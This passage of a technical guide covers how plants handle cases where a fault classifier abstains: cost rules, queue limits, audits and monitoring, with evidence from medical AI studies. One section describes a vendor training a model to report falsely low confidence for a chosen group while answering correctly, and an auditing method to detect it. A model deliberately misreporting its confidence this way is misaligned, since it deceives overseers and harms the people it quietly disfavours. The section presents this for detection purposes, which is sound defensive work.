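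Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish inputs that look different but belong to known categories from inputs whose true category the classifier has never seen. A known bearing fault recorded by a new brand of sensor is the first kind, and the classifier may still identify it correctly. When a fault type is missing from the classifier's list of labels, any fault it names will be wrong. A held-out test should include both kinds of shift if the plant expects both.

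Better confidence scores help to some extent, but the operator must still choose a threshold. Heng and Soh score each new case by comparing it with past cases the classifier got right and past cases it got wrong, and report that this consistently beats existing scores when inputs shift. But more elaborate scores give the developer more ways to overfit. Chapagai and colleagues combined a model's confidence with a measure of how closely its attention focused on the chest. At the training hospital, close focus went with slightly more errors, so the combined score was lower when focus was close. In X-rays from Vietnam the relationship reversed, and the combined score detected errors less well than confidence alone.

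Some checks do transfer well. *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (2026) tested seven models that separate good vibration recordings from bad ones. All seven were more than 99% accurate on unseen data without retraining. The paper presents this as evidence that the method works across turbines and wind farms. Faulty recordings may look much the same everywhere, while the signs of a failing machine depend on its load, age and surroundings. If so, operators can more safely reuse another site's data-quality check than its failure threshold.

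### Six failures per site

The number of failures is the main limit on all the tests that count misses. If the invented company's 90 failures are spread evenly over 14 sites, each site has about 6. A classifier that catches 5 of 6 has an observed sensitivity of 83%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 36% to 99.6%. Even if it catches all 6, the interval extends down to 54%.

Some sites will also look bad by chance. Even if the classifier's true sensitivity is 85% at every site, there is about a 50% chance that it will catch 3 or fewer of the 6 failures at one or more of the 14 sites. An operator who resets a site's threshold in response would be overfitting it to noise. Measuring a sensitivity of about 85% to within 10 percentage points requires roughly 49 failures per site.

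Pooling results across sites uses the failures more efficiently. When the operator leaves out each site in turn, the classifier judges each of the 90 failures using thresholds set without data from that failure's site. If it catches 76 of them, the pooled sensitivity is 84%, with an interval from about 75% to 91%. This is good evidence about the typical failure at sites like these but poor evidence about any single site, since the total would be the same if one site caught 2 of its 6 failures and the others caught 74 of 84.

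A compromise is to divide the sites into two groups by a feature that there is reason to think causes trouble, such as sensor age. With 45 failures in each group, the margin of error is about 10 points. The operator should choose the feature before looking at the results, because if there are enough possible groupings, one will show a large difference by chance.

Longer follow-up adds failures at each site. At 6 a year, three years give 18, and catching 15 of them narrows the interval to between 59% and 96%. But repeated breakdowns of one bad pump provide less information than breakdowns of different pumps, and the classifier, sensors and staff may all change within three years. The operator should therefore save every machine's evidence on the day of each verdict. They can then run each new version of the classifier on the saved evidence and compare its answers with failures that have already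 happened.

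## Decide what happens to abstained cases and monitor them

If a plant hasn't decided what to do when the classifier abstains, the machine keeps running and no one is told. There are at least five better options.

| Default action | When it fits | Example for a pump |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The expected loss from a failure exceeds the cost of looking | An engineer opens the pump this week |
| Collect a named measurement | One missing item could settle the case | A technician takes a reading with a portable vibration meter |
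| Treat as failing until shown otherwise | A missed failure could hurt someone or stop the plant, or the missing evidence is itself a sign of trouble | The plant switches to its standby pump |
| Wait until a fixed date | New evidence is due soon and this kind of fault develops slowly | An engineer opens the pump at the March shutdown |
| Accept the risk on record | Finding a failure would cost more than it is expected to save | A named manager signs off for six months |

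Accepting a risk on record doesn't change the pump's condition, but it leaves a log entry of who accepted the risk and why. If the pump then breaks down, the plant can use that entry to count the failure and reconsider the decision.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that an abstained machine is failing, $L$ the loss that an inspection would prevent and $c$ the cost of the inspection. The plant should inspect when

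$$pL > c.$$

Suppose a failure would cost 10,000 dollars and an inspection costs 200. At a failure probability of 4%, the expected loss is 400 dollars, so the inspection is worthwhile. At 1%, the expected loss is 100 dollars, which is less than the inspection costs. The break-even probability is 2%, or 2.5% if inspectors detect only 80% of faults.

An audit sample can supply $p$, but one average for the whole category can be misleading. In the earlier audit of 600 abstained assets, 5 of the 75 machines inspected at an old site were failing, compared with 1 of the 75 inspected at a new site. The weighted average is 2.4%, so under a single rule the plant would inspect all 600, spending 120,000 dollars to prevent losses of about 144,000. Inspecting only the 120 machines at the old site would cost 24,000 dollars and prevent losses of about 80,000, which more than doubles the net gain. The new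 site's rate is based on a single failure, and its 95% interval extends to about 7%, so the plant should keep sampling there.

A cheap measurement can be worthwhile where an inspection isn't. Suppose a portable vibration reading costs 40 dollars, detects 90% of failing pumps and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy ones, and an engineer opens every pump with an alarm. At a failure probability of 1%, about 11% of pumps need opening, so measuring and opening cost an average of 62 dollars per pump and prevent an average loss of 90 dollars. At 4%, measuring first has a net gain of about 294 dollars per pump, compared with 200 dollars for opening every pump without measuring.

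Waiting can also be cheaper. Suppose an inspection would cost only 50 dollars during next month's shutdown, and a quarter of failing pumps would break down before then. For a pump at 4%, waiting costs 150 dollars in total, 100 in expected losses and 50 for the inspection, compared with 200 for inspecting now. If half the failing pumps would break down before the shutdown, waiting costs 250 dollars.

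### Put critical machines first

A plant that can't inspect every machine should rank them by the expected loss that each dollar of inspection prevents. The figures in this example are invented.

| Machine | Chance of failing | Loss if it fails | Expected loss | Cost of inspection | Expected loss per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler feed pump | 1% | 150,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 5.0 |
| Cooling-water pump | 4% | 10,000 | 400 | 200 | 2.0 |
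| Conveyor gearbox | 6% | 15,000 | 900 | 600 | 1.5 |
| Sump pump with a spare | 12% | 1,000 | 120 | 200 | 0.6 |

Ranking the machines by chance of failure alone would reverse the order. The gearbox has a higher expected loss than the cooling-water pump, but inspecting the gearbox means stopping the conveyor. The sump pump is the most likely to be failing, but the cheapest choice is still to accept that risk and record the decision.

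A plant can start with the priority ratings in its maintenance software. If a machine's failure could injure someone, dollar figures are a poor guide, and the machine should be treated as failing until someone shows otherwise, whatever its priority rating.

### Eye screening that counts unreadable images as positive

Australian guidelines recommend referring patients for an eye examination if a screener cannot see the retina. In *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Scheetz, Koca and colleagues (2021) applied this policy to an AI system that looks for eye damage from diabetes. They tested it at two hospital clinics and three Aboriginal medical services, and decided in advance to count as positive any image the AI could not grade.

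The results suggest why this is sensible. Human graders could not reach a diagnosis for 33 of the 236 patients because images were missing or unreadable. Cataracts were the cause for 7 of them, so their bad images were a sign of eye disease. The 33 were also older than the other patients (a median of 65 years against 56) and had lived with diabetes for longer (20 years against 13). Similarly, missing data from a pump's sensor can be a sign of a fault if the pump has shaken the sensor loose.

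The policy protects only patients whose images the AI recognizes as unreadable. For 7 of the 33, the AI reported no eye damage that needed a referral. A referral also helps only if the patient goes. The screening produced 28 referrals for new findings, 9 of them for unreadable images. Three months later, Scheetz and colleagues reached 15 of the 28 patients, and 9 of those 15 had seen a specialist. Attendance was between 32% and 79%, depending on how many of the other 13 went. Forgetting was the most common reason for not going, and the researchers suggest that clinics book the appointments themselves. The equivalent in a plant is a work order with a date and a name on it, which is harder to forget than a dashboard label.

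### Look for more evidence before deciding

COMPOSER, the sepsis program that can answer "indeterminate", now has an extension that searches for more evidence when its risk score is borderline (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). A score above 0.75 raises an alarm. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the patient's clinical notes for specific signs, such as low blood pressure or a suspected bacterial infection. A separate calculation then ranks sepsis and 18 similar conditions by likelihood. The system raises an alarm if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

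In a six-week trial covering 754 emergency visits, 58% of alarms were correct with the language model, compared with 25% for COMPOSER alone, and sensitivity was the same at 71%. The language model ran only about 10 times a day. On earlier records, asking the same model directly whether a borderline patient had sepsis gave a sensitivity of 34% instead of 72%. A plant that uses a language model to read old work orders should likewise ask about specific signs, such as noise, leaks and repeated repairs.

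The drop in false alarms may be smaller than it appears. Shashikumar and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if a patient had sepsis and severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but counted it as false only if a patient did not have sepsis and severe sepsis ranked first. The trial also ran silently, so it cannot show whether patients benefited.

The system's default matters more for a plant. If the notes don't support sepsis, the system raises no alarm, so a borderline patient with sparse notes gets the same result as a healthy one. The search also covers only borderline scores, not the cases COMPOSER calls "indeterminate". If a search of a pump's work orders finds nothing, the next step should be a measurement.

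#### Let the model choose between asking and handing over

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* tested whether language models can choose the next step themselves. Three models saw 50 synthetic patient cases, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. They could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item of evidence or hand the case to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence, Alibaba's Qwen asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Google's Gemini and 2% for OpenAI's GPT. In a plant, ordinary code should check that someone can take any measurement the model requests.

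The researchers also compared the items Qwen chose with items drawn at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving an item it had chosen and 57% of the time after a random one, but 65% of its diagnoses were correct with chosen items and 67% with random ones. More evidence may make a model more likely to answer without making it more accurate, so a plant should separately check the verdicts that follow a new measurement.

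#### A label is not an action

Some systems separate the label from the decision to involve a person. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for doctors' notes in which "Unknown" is one of six labels. A separate set of rules then accepts the label or sends the note for review. In a test on 5,000 notes, the rules accepted 72.3%, and 84.4% of those labels were correct, compared with 71.5% of labels overall. That means only about 38% of the labels sent for review were correct, so the rules were good at finding labels that were likely to be wrong.

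This design checks whether a label is right, but a machine may need inspection even when its label is right. A classifier can be correct and fully confident that a pump has too little data. If the software sends only doubtful labels to an engineer, nobody will visit that pump. "Not enough data" should therefore trigger its default action however confident the classifier is.

### Judge the classifier and its reviewers together

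The READY tests, which Chatrath and colleagues published in September 2026, set one accuracy target for an AI system and its human reviewer combined. If the system sends a share $s$ of cases to review, is right on a share $a$ of the rest, and the reviewer is right on a share $h$, their combined accuracy is

$$(1-s)\,a + s\,h.$$

The researchers used 375 hospital audit cases to choose a confidence threshold for each AI system, aiming for combined accuracy 5 points above the 76% target. They then fixed the threshold and tested it on 375 other cases. A system passed only if the lower 95% confidence limit for combined accuracy was at least 76%.

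| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Share of cases sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Combined accuracy | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Share sent to review if reviewers are right 80% of the time instead of 90% | 41.6% | 68.8% |

The two systems are almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 needs less review because its confidence predicts its errors better. Over 1,500 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 588 reviews and Sonnet 5 444. The gap widens if reviewers are less accurate than the assumed 90%. They may well be, because they receive the cases on which the system was least confident, and these may be difficult for people too.

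A system can also fail the test by sending too few cases to review. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, sent only 10.9% and reached a combined accuracy of 76.2%, but its lower limit was 72.5%. Buyers should compare systems at several targets, because a comparison at a single target can be unfair to a system whose stated confidence moves in large steps. Qwen3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy without review, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, yet Qwen needed to send 61.9% of cases to review and MiniMax 33.9%.

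READY also treats a correct "lack of data" answer as a success. That was the right answer in 123 of the 750 cases, and if a system gives it with high confidence, the case isn't referred to anyone. This is reasonable for an audit of past records. In a plant, the score would need another term for whether someone then obtained the data.

### Keep the queue short enough to work through

Sending 600 abstentions to a maintenance team could swamp it, and people who receive too many alerts may start to ignore them all. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) found that nurses did respond when alerts were few. The sepsis model, COMPOSER, produced about 235 alerts a month at two emergency departments, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses closed only 5.9% without responding. The death rate among sepsis patients was 9.5%, against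 an expected 11.4%, although the study was not randomized and the fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

Those alerts were for patients with high risk scores. COMPOSER kept the list short partly by raising no alarm for "indeterminate" cases. The study is therefore good evidence for keeping alert lists short, but it doesn't show that staff could also have handled every abstention.

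A plant can shorten its list without ignoring any machine by grouping abstentions by cause. Suppose 200 of the 600 machines lost their data when 20 network gateways failed, and another 150 are valves excluded by a badly chosen evidence rule because they lack vibration readings. Technicians can repair the gateways, and engineers can write and test a suitable rule for valves. That leaves 250 machines. If the cost rule selects 100 of them, the plant has 20 repairs, one rule change and 100 inspections. After the repairs and the rule change, the classifier can judge the 350 machines they affected, some of which will need attention.

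If more cases still arrive than engineers can inspect, the plant should raise its cut-off. Suppose 60 new cases a month pass the cost rule and the team can inspect 50. The backlog will reach 120 within a year, and nobody will be inspecting the machines at the back of the queue. The team should instead inspect the 50 with the highest expected loss per dollar of inspection cost and give the other 10 a different default action with a date. The plant should hire a contractor if the expected loss from the highest-ranked machine left out is more than the contractor's fee, for example if the loss is $900 and the fee is $400.

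### When someone benefits from an abstention

A company that penalizes bad verdicts but not missing ones gives people a reason to withhold data or verdicts. A site manager whose bonus shrinks with every "needs attention" label can leave a dead sensor in place or file work orders late. A vendor whose contract limits false alarms can tighten the threshold until its doubtful flags become "not enough data", and in both cases the log shows no wrong verdict.

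The simplest remedy is to score "not enough data" no better than "needs attention", so that sites gain nothing by hiding a reading. This would be unfair to old sites with poor equipment unless the company also paid for their sensors and exempted faults that the site reported promptly. The company can also look at the last readings before each sensor went silent. If 12 of 20 silent sensors had last shown rising vibration, compared with only a tenth of the others, someone should inspect those machines. The pattern doesn't prove cheating, because a failing pump can also disable its own sensor.

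#### Detect confidence that is too low

A vendor could also train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while still giving correct answers, so an accuracy test would miss it. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The paper's detection method compares confidence with accuracy.

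1. An auditor collects cases with known outcomes that the vendor has not seen, including enough from every group that matters.
2. The model answers every case and reports its confidence, even where it would normally abstain.
3. The auditor sorts the cases into bands by confidence and calculates the gap in each band:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\,\text{share of answers that are correct} - \text{average confidence}\,\right|$$

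4. If the gap in any band exceeds a tolerance set beforehand, the auditor investigates.

Checking each band matters because an average can hide a large gap in a small group. In a test on loan data, the affected applicants made up about 2% of cases. The average gap rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but the gap in the affected band was 11 points.

A vendor may refuse to reveal its model or may report invented confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the vendor prove cryptographically that the scores came from its model without disclosing the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model but about five and a half minutes for a model that estimates age from photographs. A plant that runs the classifier on its own computers can do the comparison without cryptography.

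The method fails if the auditor's cases don't include the affected group, and it became less effective as their coverage of that group decreased. A large gap can also have an innocent cause, such as poor training. And the method cannot detect a site that withholds readings, because the model's uncertainty is justified when those readings are missing.

Audit samples work well for this check if the classifier logs the verdict it would have given for each abstained case. Suppose engineers inspect 50 pumps of one make on which the classifier abstained and find that 47 of the unreported verdicts were correct, though their average confidence was 60%. The 95% interval for the accuracy is about 83% to 99%, so the confidence is clearly too low for these pumps, and the vendor should explain why.

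### What to monitor

At the San Diego hospitals, Boussina and colleagues tracked the median of every input against limits from the training data. They also checked sensitivity and the share of alarms that were correct every two weeks, and decided in advance how far performance could drop before they retrained the model. A plant can copy these checks, but they may not reveal neglected abstentions, so the plant should add four more.

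- Reason codes: the log should state which rule caused each abstention, which item was missing and what somebody then did about it. The San Diego nurses chose between "no infection suspected", "treatment in progress" and "will notify doctor", which let the researchers compare how soon patients received antibiotics after each response. A plant could use "sensor replaced", "fault found", "no fault found" and "risk accepted".
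- Age of each abstention: the clock should start at the first abstention and keep running when the classifier tries again, or a pump that has lacked data for a year will look like a new case every morning. Accepted risks also need an expiry date. In San Diego, a nurse's response silenced the alert for 8 or 12 hours, after which it could return.
- Trend by site: a steady rate can hide movement, so the plant should count the machines that enter and leave the category each month. A sudden rise may follow a network fault, a change in how technicians file work orders or a new bonus scheme.
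- Share of later failures last labelled "not enough data": if 9 of the 20 breakdowns in a quarter came from this category, the share would be 45%, compared with 27% of failing machines in the invented plant. But the 95% interval runs from 23% to 68%, so one quarter isn't enough to show that things have got worse. The plant should use the last label from before the breakdown, because the emergency repair adds records that may turn "not enough data" into a verdict.
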